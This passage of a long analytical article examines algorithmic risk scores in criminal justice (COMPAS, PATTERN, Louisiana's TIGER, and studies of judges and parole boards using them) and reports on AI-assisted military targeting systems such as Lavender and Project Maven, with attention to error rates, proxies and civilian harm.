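A court therefore has to choose between equal calibration and equal false positive rates. If calibration is unequal, a judge who treats equal scores equally holds one group to a stricter standard. The false positive rate is closer to what an innocent person experiences, but it depends on who else is in the group. Suppose police arrest another 500 people from the first group, none of whom will reoffend, and the score correctly rates them all as low risk. The false positive rate falls from 43 to 22 percent, but the same 217 people are still wrongly flagged.

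That weakness is a good reason not to treat a gap in false positive rates as proof of bias. The National Institute of Justice cites Goel and colleagues, who similarly argue that such gaps often reflect the populations more than the algorithm.

### How much the theorem explains

PATTERN has a gap much like the one in COMPAS. Among men who were not rearrested, it rated 41 percent of Black men and 19 percent of white men as medium or high risk. The two groups' rearrest rates differed, at 50 and 43 percent, so the theorem applies. But the theorem shows only that some inequality is unavoidable, and defenders of a score sometimes cite it as though it accounted for the whole gap.

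The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much of the gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in reoffending rates. If PATTERN had had the same PPV and FNR for both groups, at the levels for men as a whole, the false positive rates would have been 33 percent for Black men and 25 percent for white men, a gap of 8 points instead of the actual 22. The same calculation on ProPublica's figures gives 42 and 26 percent, which is about three quarters of the gap in COMPAS. Some of the remaining gap arises because more Black men score above the cut-off, which can happen even with a calibrated score, but some of PATTERN's gap comes from a fault in the score.

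The official reviews call this fault differential prediction. PATTERN's general scale overstates the risk of Black and Hispanic men relative to white men. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be rearrested than white men with the same score, and Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely. The scale understates the risk of Native American men, who were 12.5 points more likely to be rearrested than white men with the same score. PATTERN therefore fails Northpointe's standard as well as ProPublica's.

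The figures for women are the clearest evidence that base rates can't fully explain the errors. Black women had a lower rearrest rate than white women, 27 percent compared with 34 percent. If base rates were causing the errors, Black women would have had fewer false positives. Instead, PATTERN rated a slightly larger share of them as medium or high risk (21 percent compared with 20) and had a higher false positive rate for them (13 percent compared with 11). At the same score, a Black woman was 7.9 points less likely to be rearrested than a white woman, up from 6.9 points among women released a year earlier.

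The consultants found much the same racial differences when they went back to the original data for version 1.2, so the switch to version 1.3 didn't cause them. The attorney general moved the cut-offs in 2022, which reduced the racial difference in ratings, but moving cut-offs can't make the same score mean the same risk for everyone. The institute calls the disparity its leading concern about PATTERN and has hired another statistician to look for a remedy, though it reports that the problem has no simple solution.

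### What an arrest measures

All the rates above come from comparing scores with arrests, so label bias can distort even the base rates. Measuring that distortion requires data on offending that don't come from the police.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two studies that measured offending separately from arrests and tickets. In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that police were more likely to arrest Black people who delivered drugs than white people who did, because officers concentrated on certain areas. Cai and colleagues used mobile phone movements to measure how many drivers were speeding, and found that police wrote more tickets in some neighbourhoods than in others with the same amount of speeding.

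Violent crimes, unlike drug crimes, usually have a victim who can describe the offender. In *Race and the Probability of Arrest* (2003), D'Alessio and Stolzenberg compared those descriptions with arrests in 17 US states. The odds of arrest were about 22 percent higher for white offenders than for Black offenders in robberies and 13 percent higher in aggravated assaults, with no notable difference for rape. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues studied violent incidents in 16 states over a decade and found that the size and even the direction of the racial difference depended on the details of the crime. Both studies cover only crimes known to the police, but neither supports the idea that violent arrests generally exaggerate offending by Black people, as drug arrests almost certainly do.

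This is the main argument for training scores on violent arrests. Predicting violence also fits the goal better, since the public has more to fear from assault than from marijuana possession. But violence is rarer and so harder to predict. PATTERN's violence scale rated 16,018 men as medium or high risk, and about two thirds of them had no violent arrest within three years.

The racial difference remains when the target is violent arrest, but on PATTERN's violence scale it changes direction. Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to have a violent arrest than white men with the same score. Whether the tool overstates or understates Black men's risk relative to white men's therefore depends on which of the two targets it uses. Policing also affects the violent category, which includes weapons offences. Officers often find these by stopping and searching people, so arrests for them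 probably depend on patrols much as drug arrests do.

Reconviction is the other possible outcome measure. A conviction requires a guilty plea or proof in court, so counting reconvictions instead of arrests would exclude many arrests of people who had done nothing. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect reconviction data, and the National Institute of Justice hopes that using the data might reduce some of PATTERN's differential prediction. As of the 2024 review, nobody knew when the data would be ready.

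Using reconviction instead of rearrest would reduce errors from false arrests but not from undetected crimes. Reconviction also depends on prosecutors, who decide which charges to drop, and on defendants, who may plead guilty to get out of jail sooner. A tool trained on violent reconvictions would probably be closer to the goal than one trained on all arrests, though there would be even fewer cases to train it on.

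### Louisiana's TIGER score

Much can depend on how officials use a score after it is built, as with Louisiana's TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). TIGER came out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it with a $1.75 million federal grant, to help prison staff choose classes and counselling. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica and Verite News in 2025 that the people most likely to reoffend were supposed to get the most help.

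At first a TIGER score could help a prisoner win release. According to LSU, Nordyke used a low score, calculated specially for the hearing, to argue for the release of Andrew Hundley, whom a court had sentenced to life without parole for a murder he committed at 15. In 2016 Hundley became the first person in the state with such a sentence to get parole. The parole board began to consider TIGER scores routinely in 2018, as one factor among several. Some members refused parole to anyone with a moderate or high score, but others gave more weight to what a prisoner had done in prison.

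After Governor Jeff Landry campaigned against early release, Louisiana lawmakers abolished parole in 2024 for nearly everyone whose crime took place after 1 August of that year. A companion law, written by State Senator Patrick McMath and signed by Landry that March, covers people who were already in prison. They can have a parole hearing only if TIGER, the state's risk assessment tool, rates them as low risk. They also need three years without a disciplinary offence, up from one, and the board must vote unanimously to release them. Anyone the board refuses must wait five years to apply again, up from two. National experts told ProPublica that no other state uses a risk score to rule out prisoners automatically.

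About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, although not all of them would otherwise have qualified for parole. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings between August and mid-December 2024 because of the scores. One of the cancelled hearings was for Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug crimes. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. His TIGER score was moderate, partly because he had once broken parole after a 1994 conviction by drinking and staying out past curfew.

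Nothing Alexander does in prison can change that. Most of TIGER's inputs are facts about the past, such as age at first arrest, work history, marijuana convictions and earlier parole violations, and none of them records what a prisoner has done to reform. PATTERN's results suggest that this omission makes predictions worse. When the consultants scored men at their last assessment instead of their first, the AUC on the general scale rose from 0.739 to 0.775. Of the men whose risk level fell during their sentence, 36 percent were rearrested, compared with 47 percent of those whose level didn't change and 65 percent of those whose level rose. Ageing accounts for about a third of the fall in men's scores, and the figures don't prove that the programmes caused the improvement. But they show that conduct in prison helps predict rearrest, and Louisiana now rejects people without considering it.

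A false positive also does more harm under the new use. When a moderate score led to counselling, a false positive meant some hours in a class that the prisoner didn't need, so a low threshold made sense. Now a false positive can mean years in prison. A threshold that suits the first purpose is far too strict for the second, even if the score is as accurate as before. Alonzo Allen had the same rating as Alexander and a similar record when the board paroled him in 2021. Nearly four years later, he was driving a truck and had not broken the terms of his release. Under the present law, no board would have heard his case. Reporters chose his case, so it doesn't show how often TIGER is wrong.

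McMath defended the law as a way to make the system more efficient, saying that hopeless applications were delaying deserving ones. But the board's own reports show that the number of cases it heard fell by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. Sheryl Ranatza, who chairs the board, said the reforms would improve public safety. The corrections department did not answer ProPublica's questions about how it uses the tool.

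Critics cite the state's own figures, which show that 22 percent of people released on parole returned to crime within five years, compared with 40 percent of those who served their full sentences. Parole boards try to choose people who are less likely to reoffend, which weakens this evidence. Critics also object on legal grounds. The US Constitution forbids a state to increase a punishment after the crime, and Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks that tying parole to a score prisoners can't improve appears to do that.

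Two years into Landry's term, ProPublica and Verite News counted 185 people paroled since he took office, down from 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the board released just over a quarter of the people it heard, down from about half. TIGER can explain part of the fall in hearings but not the drop in the approval rate, because everyone who now gets a hearing has already passed its screening. That drop is more likely due to the unanimity rule and to Landry's appointees, who hold five of the board's seven seats. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, attributed it to harder cases, saying that reforms in 2017 had already released many nonviolent prisoners.

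The restrictions were still in force in May 2026, when Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026) examined their possible cost in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*. The Crime and Justice Institute, a nonpartisan research group, expects the rollback of parole to double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion in new prisons. The population has grown by about 1,700 so far, too little to confirm the forecast.

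Landry has made one exception to the parole limits, for undocumented immigrants, so that the government could deport them, ProPublica reported. A better target variable wouldn't settle the argument over TIGER, because much of the argument is about whether people who have reformed should be released early at all, which Landry opposes.

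## What changed when courts and parole boards adopted risk scores

Validation studies measure how well a score predicts arrests, but an accurate score helps only if it changes officials' decisions. Researchers who simulated what would have happened if courts and parole boards had followed a score exactly estimated large gains. Studies of what happened after officials received scores found much smaller ones.

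The tools spread before much of this evidence existed. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites a 2019 survey in which many US jurisdictions had adopted a pretrial tool within the previous five years.

### Simulated gains in New York City's bail courts

In New York City, a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial has to predict whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes this prediction as very hard even for experienced judges. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a machine-learning model could do better. The study used city cases from 2008 to 2013 and gave the model only information that judges had at the hearing.

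The comparison is difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court if released, a problem known as selective labels. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The model then takes the lenient judge's 90 and jails the 10 with the highest predicted risk. If 6 of those 10 were among the 18 who missed court, only 12 of the remaining 80 missed it, 3 fewer than under the strict judge. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, because the model chose only among people the lenient judge had released.

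In one simulation, the model's choices cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures means failing to appear in court, but the simulated gains extended to every category of crime, including violent crime. The model could also achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

This is good evidence that judges were jailing many of the wrong people, if the aim was to get defendants back to court, but weaker evidence of the exact size of the gains. The comparison between judges stops at the release rate of the most lenient one, so it doesn't test the model on defendants whom every judge would jail. The main simulation re-ranks all defendants, so its results also depend on an assumption about how the jailed ones would have behaved if released.

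### Simulated parole releases

Parole boards usually release a much smaller share of the people they see than courts do, so it is unknown for more of them what they would have done if released. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, studied the New York State Parole Board, which granted just under 20 percent of applications between 2012 and 2015. They trained a model to predict arrests within three years, using 91 facts about each of 4,168 men whom the board had released. The model predicted much the same risks for the men the board refused as for the men it released.

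The table compares the board's decisions in 2015 with what it could have achieved by releasing the lowest-risk prisoners.

| | Release rate possible at the same arrest rates | Any arrest, at the actual release rate | Violent felony arrest, at the actual release rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's decisions | 20 percent | 33 percent | 6 percent |
| Model, if refused men are as risky as predicted | 80 percent | 10 percent | 2 percent |
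| Model, if refused men are twice as risky as predicted | 49 percent | 17 percent | 3 percent |

The last row allows for the possibility that the board saw warning signs that weren't in the data. Laqueur and Copus looked for evidence of such signs in three places:

- If the board had refused people because of lasting warning signs, it should have gone on refusing them. At second hearings, usually two years later, it released 24 percent of them, slightly more than the 20 percent that the model had predicted from their first hearings.
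- Another 6,784 refused men left prison when their sentences ran out. The model predicted their arrests accurately overall, but 11.7 percent had a violent felony arrest, compared with a prediction of 9 percent.
- In 2017 the board's release rate rose to 31 percent, so it probably freed some people it would previously have refused. Police arrested 17.6 percent of that year's parolees within a year, compared with a prediction of 15 percent. If the extra parolees account for the whole difference, they were about 50 percent riskier than predicted.

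Since the largest of these errors is about 50 percent, doubling the predicted risk seems reasonably cautious.

The release rates in the first column hold constant the share of released people whom police arrest, but the number of arrests rises as the board releases more people. With 1,000 applicants, the board releases 200, and police arrest about 66 of them within three years. Releasing 800 at the same arrest rate leads to about 264 arrests. Of the 600 additional people released, police don't arrest about 400, and most of the others would have left prison eventually. Whether releasing more people is worthwhile depends on how the public weighs time in prison against crime.

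Laqueur and Copus also estimate that if the board had released everybody, the arrest rate would have been 35 percent instead of 31, and the violent arrest rate 8 percent instead of 6.9. If those estimates are right, the people released were only slightly less likely to be arrested than the applicants as a whole, even though the board refused four fifths of applications.

The board may have had aims other than preventing violence. About 1 percent of people paroled after a second-degree murder conviction were arrested again for a violent crime, compared with almost 12 percent of those paroled after a third-degree burglary conviction. A board that cared only about preventing violence would have released more of the first group and fewer of the second. Laqueur and Copus suspect that the board was pursuing retribution or protecting itself from political blame, though they can't rule out poor prediction.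 They use their model to evaluate the board's decisions and don't recommend that the model make them.

A 2011 law required New York's parole board to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, and the board adopted the COMPAS risk score. A later review of 168 hearings in which the board refused parole found that most of the prisoners had low-risk scores. The board's release rate had risen above 40 percent by 2018, after critical press coverage and the appointment of six new commissioners. Nobody has proved that those events caused the rise, but the board adopted COMPAS well before the rise began.

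### Pennsylvania's parole forecasts

Pennsylvania's parole board introduced machine-learning forecasts in a way that let researchers measure their effect. After parolees shot and killed two police officers in 2008, the state reviewed its parole system, and federal money later paid for a new risk tool. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) explains that the tool predicted no arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or an arrest for a violent crime. It also rated each forecast's reliability, or how consistently the algorithm reached the same answer.

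In the second half of 2012, some forecasts reached the parole board before the hearing and others arrived too late. The tool still produced the late forecasts, so Berk could compare the board's decisions on prisoners with the same forecast when it had seen the forecast and when it had not. At first hearings, the board paroled 62 percent of prisoners when it had no forecast and 58 percent when it had one.

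The comparison was not quite a random experiment because staff gave priority to prisoners serving time for violent crimes. These prisoners made up 54 percent of the group with forecasts and 34 percent of the group without, and the board paroled them about 10 percentage points less often than others. This imbalance alone could account for roughly 2 points of the 4-point drop, which leaves little effect on the overall release rate.

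The forecasts did change who got parole. The table shows the share paroled at first hearings when the forecast was highly reliable.

| Forecast | Current crime nonviolent: not seen | Current crime nonviolent: seen | Current crime violent: not seen | Current crime violent: seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70 percent | 73 percent | 58 percent | 60 percent |
| Nonviolent arrest | 51 percent | 52 percent | 47 percent | 45 percent |
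| Violent arrest | 54 percent | 39 percent | 40 percent | 41 percent |

The only large change was a fall of 15 percentage points in the parole rate for people who were in prison for a nonviolent crime but were predicted to commit a violent one. The board had traditionally judged danger by the current crime, which in these cases suggested less danger than the forecast did. When the forecast was reassuring, the board hardly changed its behaviour, even for people serving time for violence.

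Berk estimated the effect on arrests with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of a cutoff that determines who receives a treatment. He concludes that, on balance, the forecasts reduced arrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes. This is the most favorable field result for parole scores, but it comes from a trial period and from a researcher who had worked on the forecasts.

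Even so, the board made only partial use of the forecasts. Before it had them, 58 percent of the people it released after a first hearing were arrested again within two years. The projected rate was about 27 percent if the board released only people who were forecast to have no new arrest. That policy would also have kept more people in prison, so the difference between the two rates isn't a fair measure of the benefit the board missed.

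### Kentucky and Virginia

Results were less encouraging in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* studied the law's effects using the records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but pretrial releases rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. After accounting for different trends across regions, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

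After Kentucky's courts adopted risk scores, detention fell slightly and missed hearings increased. Some increase is unsurprising when courts release more people, but supporters of risk scores had claimed that courts could greatly reduce detention without harming public safety by choosing better whom to release.

Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain nonviolent felonies, to help steer low-risk offenders away from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argue that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Virginia's judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no solid evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

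Age explains part of this disappointing result. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them higher risk scores. But judges have traditionally been more lenient with young defendants, on the view that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same act. They remained lenient despite the high scores, so one of the tool's best predictors had limited influence on sentences.

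### Why the real gains were smaller

A simulation assumes officials follow the score every time, and it usually counts any departure as a loss. If a judge also cares about something the score leaves out, the simulated gain will be too large. Economists call this omitted payoff bias. Kleinberg and colleagues tried to address it by checking other aims judges might have, such as preventing violence and reducing racial disparities. Mercy and deserved punishment are harder to check because arrest records don't measure either.

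In Kentucky and Virginia, the scores also lost influence over time, and judges had little reason to keep following them. A judge who follows a low score and releases someone who then commits murder may face public anger, while the public rarely learns of a needless detention. This could also explain why Pennsylvania's board responded more to high risk scores than to low ones.

Judges may also apply the same score unevenly. In Harris County, Texas, judges departed from the pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time, according to *Judging Risk*. A federal judge held the county's cash-bail system unconstitutional because its decisions were arbitrary in practice. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment with written cases in which seeing a score made judges less likely to imprison affluent defendants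 and more likely to imprison poor ones.

### When an override is a mistake

When a judge overrides a score, she may disagree with its prediction or want to release more people. To tell which, researchers can compare her results with what the score would have achieved at her release rate. If fewer of the people she releases miss court or commit crimes, she probably has useful information that the score leaves out. Economists who applied this test to bail judges found that about 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and about 10 percent did better. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

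Those figures are a strong argument against assuming that human discretion improves predictions. They don't show that 90 percent of judges were acting wrongly, because the test can't distinguish deliberate mercy from a mistake about risk. Suppose a judge releases a 20-year-old with a 50 percent chance of missing court and jails a 45-year-old with a 30 percent chance. The court's records don't show whether she misjudged the risks or knew them and believed that jail would do the younger man more damage.

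*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) shows what researchers need in order to tell whether a judge predicts badly or has other aims. No pattern of decisions can prove that she predicts badly if every fact about a defendant might affect her aims, or if there is no limit on what jailed defendants might have done if released. Researchers therefore need to specify which facts may affect her aims and which should affect only her predictions. They also need a limit on the missing outcomes, which they can get from the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

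The researchers then compare two groups of defendants, x and x′, who are alike in every fact that may affect the judge's aims. Her decisions contain a prediction mistake if:

P(misses court | released, x) > highest possible P(misses court | jailed, x′)

Suppose the researchers accept that a judge may legitimately treat 20-year-olds more leniently than 45-year-olds. She might still release 20-year-olds who have often missed court, half of whom miss it again, while jailing 20-year-olds with clean records, at most 30 percent of whom would have missed it. Leniency toward the young can't explain those choices, because both groups are the same age.

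Rambachan applied this test to New York City's judges and estimated that at least 20 percent of them made systematic prediction mistakes. These judges didn't distinguish sharply enough between the safest and the riskiest defendants. The estimate is a minimum, so other judges may have made such mistakes too. It is much lower than the figure of 90 percent partly because the test allows for private information and for aims that differ between judges. Rambachan points out that Kleinberg and colleagues had to treat judges as sharing the same aims and information.

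He also simulated replacing the judges who made these mistakes with an algorithm. When the algorithm decided only the cases of the very safest and very riskiest defendants, results never got worse, and they improved by up to 20 percent on a worst-case measure that combined missed hearings with detention. Letting it decide all of these judges' cases made results up to 25 percent worse under some weightings of missed hearings and detention. A court could therefore benefit from using a score in the clearest cases and still have good reason to leave the others to judges.

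The test's result depends on which aims the researchers allow, and the data can't settle that choice. Virginia judges' leniency toward young defendants looks like bad prediction if the researchers rule out age as an aim. If they allow it, much of that leniency looks like a correction to a score that predicts only reoffending. Laws that state which considerations judges may weigh can settle part of the question.

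Courts could make overrides of risk scores easier to evaluate by recording the reason for each one at the time. Some reasons are claims about risk, such as a new job that isn't on file. Later outcomes can test these claims, because if the reasons are sound, people released for them should do better than their scores predict. Outcomes can't refute a decision to show mercy, but researchers can check such decisions for consistency. If a judge cites youth, they can check whether she does so equally for defendants of different races, and whether she makes the same choice after seeing how much risk it adds.

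When officials are stricter than a risk score recommends, their decisions are harder to check because the person stays locked up. Researchers need outcomes for people released by more lenient judges, or for people who leave when their sentences end, as Laqueur and Copus had. Louisiana has made this problem worse, because its parole board can now overrule TIGER only by refusing someone. The board can no longer parole prisoners with moderate or high scores and see which of them stay out of trouble.

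## Case reports on AI-assisted military targeting

Researchers could test PATTERN and COMPAS because they had records of who was arrested again. No armed force has published comparable data on a targeting system. Public knowledge of these systems comes from leaks, journalists' interviews with unnamed officers, official statements and casualty counts. Unnamed officers may want to shift blame, and spokespeople defend their institutions. Casualty monitors can count the reported dead, but they rarely know which strikes involved software. Researchers can use this evidence to establish in some detail what happened, but not to calculate a system's error rate.

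The main proxy in targeting is resemblance to known targets, such as when a man's phone use and contacts are similar to those of known fighters. But an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and resemblance does not show whether it is. Commanders often add a second proxy, the number of targets produced, because it is much easier to measure than the military value of each strike. Since neither proxy measures civilian deaths, a system can do well on both while many civilians die.

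### What "90 percent accurate" can mean

Press reports tend to give one accuracy figure for a targeting system, but very different systems can have the same figure. Suppose 30,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 are fighters, and a system classifies 90 percent of fighters and 90 percent of everyone else correctly. It flags 27,000 fighters and 97,000 of the other 970,000 people, so only 22 percent of the people on its list are fighters.

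The table compares this with two other meanings of the same figure.

| What the 90 percent refers to | People flagged | Fighters among them |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters correctly flagged, and non-fighters correctly left alone | 124,000 | 27,000 (22 percent) |
| Flagged people who are fighters | 30,000 | 27,000 (90 percent) |
| All people classified correctly | 70,000, for example | Possibly none |

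The last row is mathematically possible. Among a million people, 30,000 of them fighters, a system that flags 70,000 civilians and misses every fighter makes 100,000 errors, so it is right 90 percent of the time. A system that flags nobody is right 97 percent of the time.

A commander needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of people flagged as fighters who really are fighters. It is shown in the middle row and is the same measure used in the COMPAS dispute. A high value is hard to achieve when fighters are rare. To find 27,000 fighters with only 3,000 false positives, a system has to classify 99.7 percent of non-fighters correctly.

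### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known 90 percent figure comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published "'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza" in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, with its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system that scored most adults in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

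According to these officers, staff manually checked a sample of several hundred marked people and concluded that 90 percent were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers treat the list as if people had compiled it. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

That kind of check measures the right quantity, the share of marked people who belong on the list. If the figure held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were there by mistake. But the checkers compared Lavender's classifications with an analyst's judgment, and an analyst working from the same intercepted calls could make the same mistakes.

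The figure also applied only to the threshold in use when staff took the sample, and the officers said the threshold kept changing. Suppose 90 percent of the 20,000 highest-scoring people are fighters, and a commander who wants more targets adds the next 17,000, of whom half are fighters. Only 72 percent of the people on the expanded list are then fighters, so the 90 percent figure from the earlier sample no longer applies.

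An officer who had worked with the data science team told Abraham that the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so a police officer or rescue worker might have the same employer as a fighter and many of the same contacts. Being on Hamas's payroll doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target. A model trained with a label that loose could predict it perfectly and still put rescue workers on the list.

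Human Rights Watch examined the Israeli systems in September 2024, using public statements and press reports. It concluded that Lavender relied on positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers give the model a list of known members and a much larger group of people whose status nobody has established. The model learns what distinguishes the known members and looks for the same traits in everyone else. This method is sensible when there are few confirmed non-members, but that shortage also makes its errors hard to measure. It is also more likely to flag people who resemble the members that intelligence agencies had already found. A doctor, brother or landlord of several fighters may share many of those traits.

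The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, rather than people. Abraham had reported on it in November 2023, and the army had described it as a tool that helps produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said in a 2023 interview that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new technology produced 100 in a day. His figures don't show how many of the buildings were military.

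The army denied the central claim about Lavender. It said that it doesn't use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one, that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts examine each target independently. The disagreement is partly about wording, since a database that combines sources can also rank people, but whether analysts examine each target independently is a question of fact. Several officers described a scoring system in similar terms, so its existence is fairly well supported. The figures of 20 seconds and 90 percent rest only on the officers' word, and the army hasn't released records that would confirm or refute them.

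### How many civilian deaths commanders allowed

Much of the harm attributed to Lavender didn't depend on its score. The officers told Abraham that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. They also said that a separate tool alerted them when a marked man entered his family home, and that the army often chose to bomb him there.

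A New York Times investigation in December 2024, based on a broader set of interviews, reached a similar conclusion about the rules. It reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack on Israel, let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was an ordinary fighter. In earlier conflicts, the limit for many strikes had been zero or about five. The army acknowledged changing its rules after the attack but said it had continued to obey the law.

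To see why the limit matters so much, suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes on marked men, 10 percent of whom are not fighters. Then 100 men die because the score wrongly marked them. If each strike also kills an average of three other civilians, well below a limit of 20, that adds 3,000 deaths. A perfect score would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and the 300 bystander deaths they cause, but 2,700 bystanders would still die in strikes on real fighters.

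Casualty records also can't show how many civilians died because of Lavender's misclassifications and how many died because of looser limits on civilian deaths. In August 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported on a leaked Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May, when Gaza's health ministry counted about 53,000 dead. The army disputed the figures. Even if they are right, the low proportion of named fighters reflects the permitted civilian toll, the weapons, the ground fighting and unidentified fighters, as well as any errors in Lavender's scores. On the evidence so far, the looser limits probably led to many more civilian deaths than the misclassifications did, though quick approval of a long list of targets meant that the limits applied to far more strikes.

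### Project Maven's early record

The US programme, Project Maven, has a longer public history. The Pentagon started it in 2017, and the name now covers two kinds of software. One is a set of image-recognition models that detect vehicles, people and other objects in drone video and satellite pictures. The other is the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. People often cite figures about one in arguments about the other.

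Journalists most often report that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts are correct 84 percent of the time. Military Times repeated these figures in March 2026 and attributed them to Pentagon data that Bloomberg had published in 2024. They therefore come from an older test of the image-recognition models and don't measure how the Maven Smart System performed in the war with Iran, which began two years later. The 60 percent rate also doesn't measure how often the models raise false alarms or how well analysts perform with their help.

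Performance also depends heavily on where and when people use the software. The first Maven models detected objects less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent, according to Katrina Manson's 2026 book "Project Maven". Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force system, separate from Maven, was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence. The general who disclosed this attributed the errors to training on the wrong data.

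One early strike shows how a correct detection can lead to a terrible result. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, draws on Manson's book and earlier interviews by the US broadcaster NPR to describe a strike about 300 metres away. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat. Barakat said the three men were farm workers on their way home from an olive press.

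The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is accurate, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to establish who was in it. When software detects more vehicles, a commander has more to check, and there may be no time to check them during a raid.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also looked for an effect across many strikes in Somalia, where the US had been attacking the armed group al-Shabaab for years. The Intercept published his analysis with the casualty monitor Airwars in November 2026. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), cites Manson's finding that Maven arrived at a US base in Somalia in December 2017. The table gives Airwars's counts for two years on either side of that date, taken from Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept article, *Project Maven Somalia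 Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. Before Maven there were about 0.39 deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike for the other 19. One in seven of 64 strikes is also only about nine, so a few badly planned attacks could change the rate a good deal.

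Maven could have contributed to the increases in both strikes and civilian deaths per strike, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But the US loosened its rules for strikes at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the 2017 changes let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Looser rules would produce both increases even without new software.

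US Africa Command officials gave Air & Space Forces Magazine another explanation for the increase in strikes (*AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, 2019). They said Somali forces had become more capable and were gathering information that led to more targets. The Intercept's article also names heavier use of private contractors as a possible cause.

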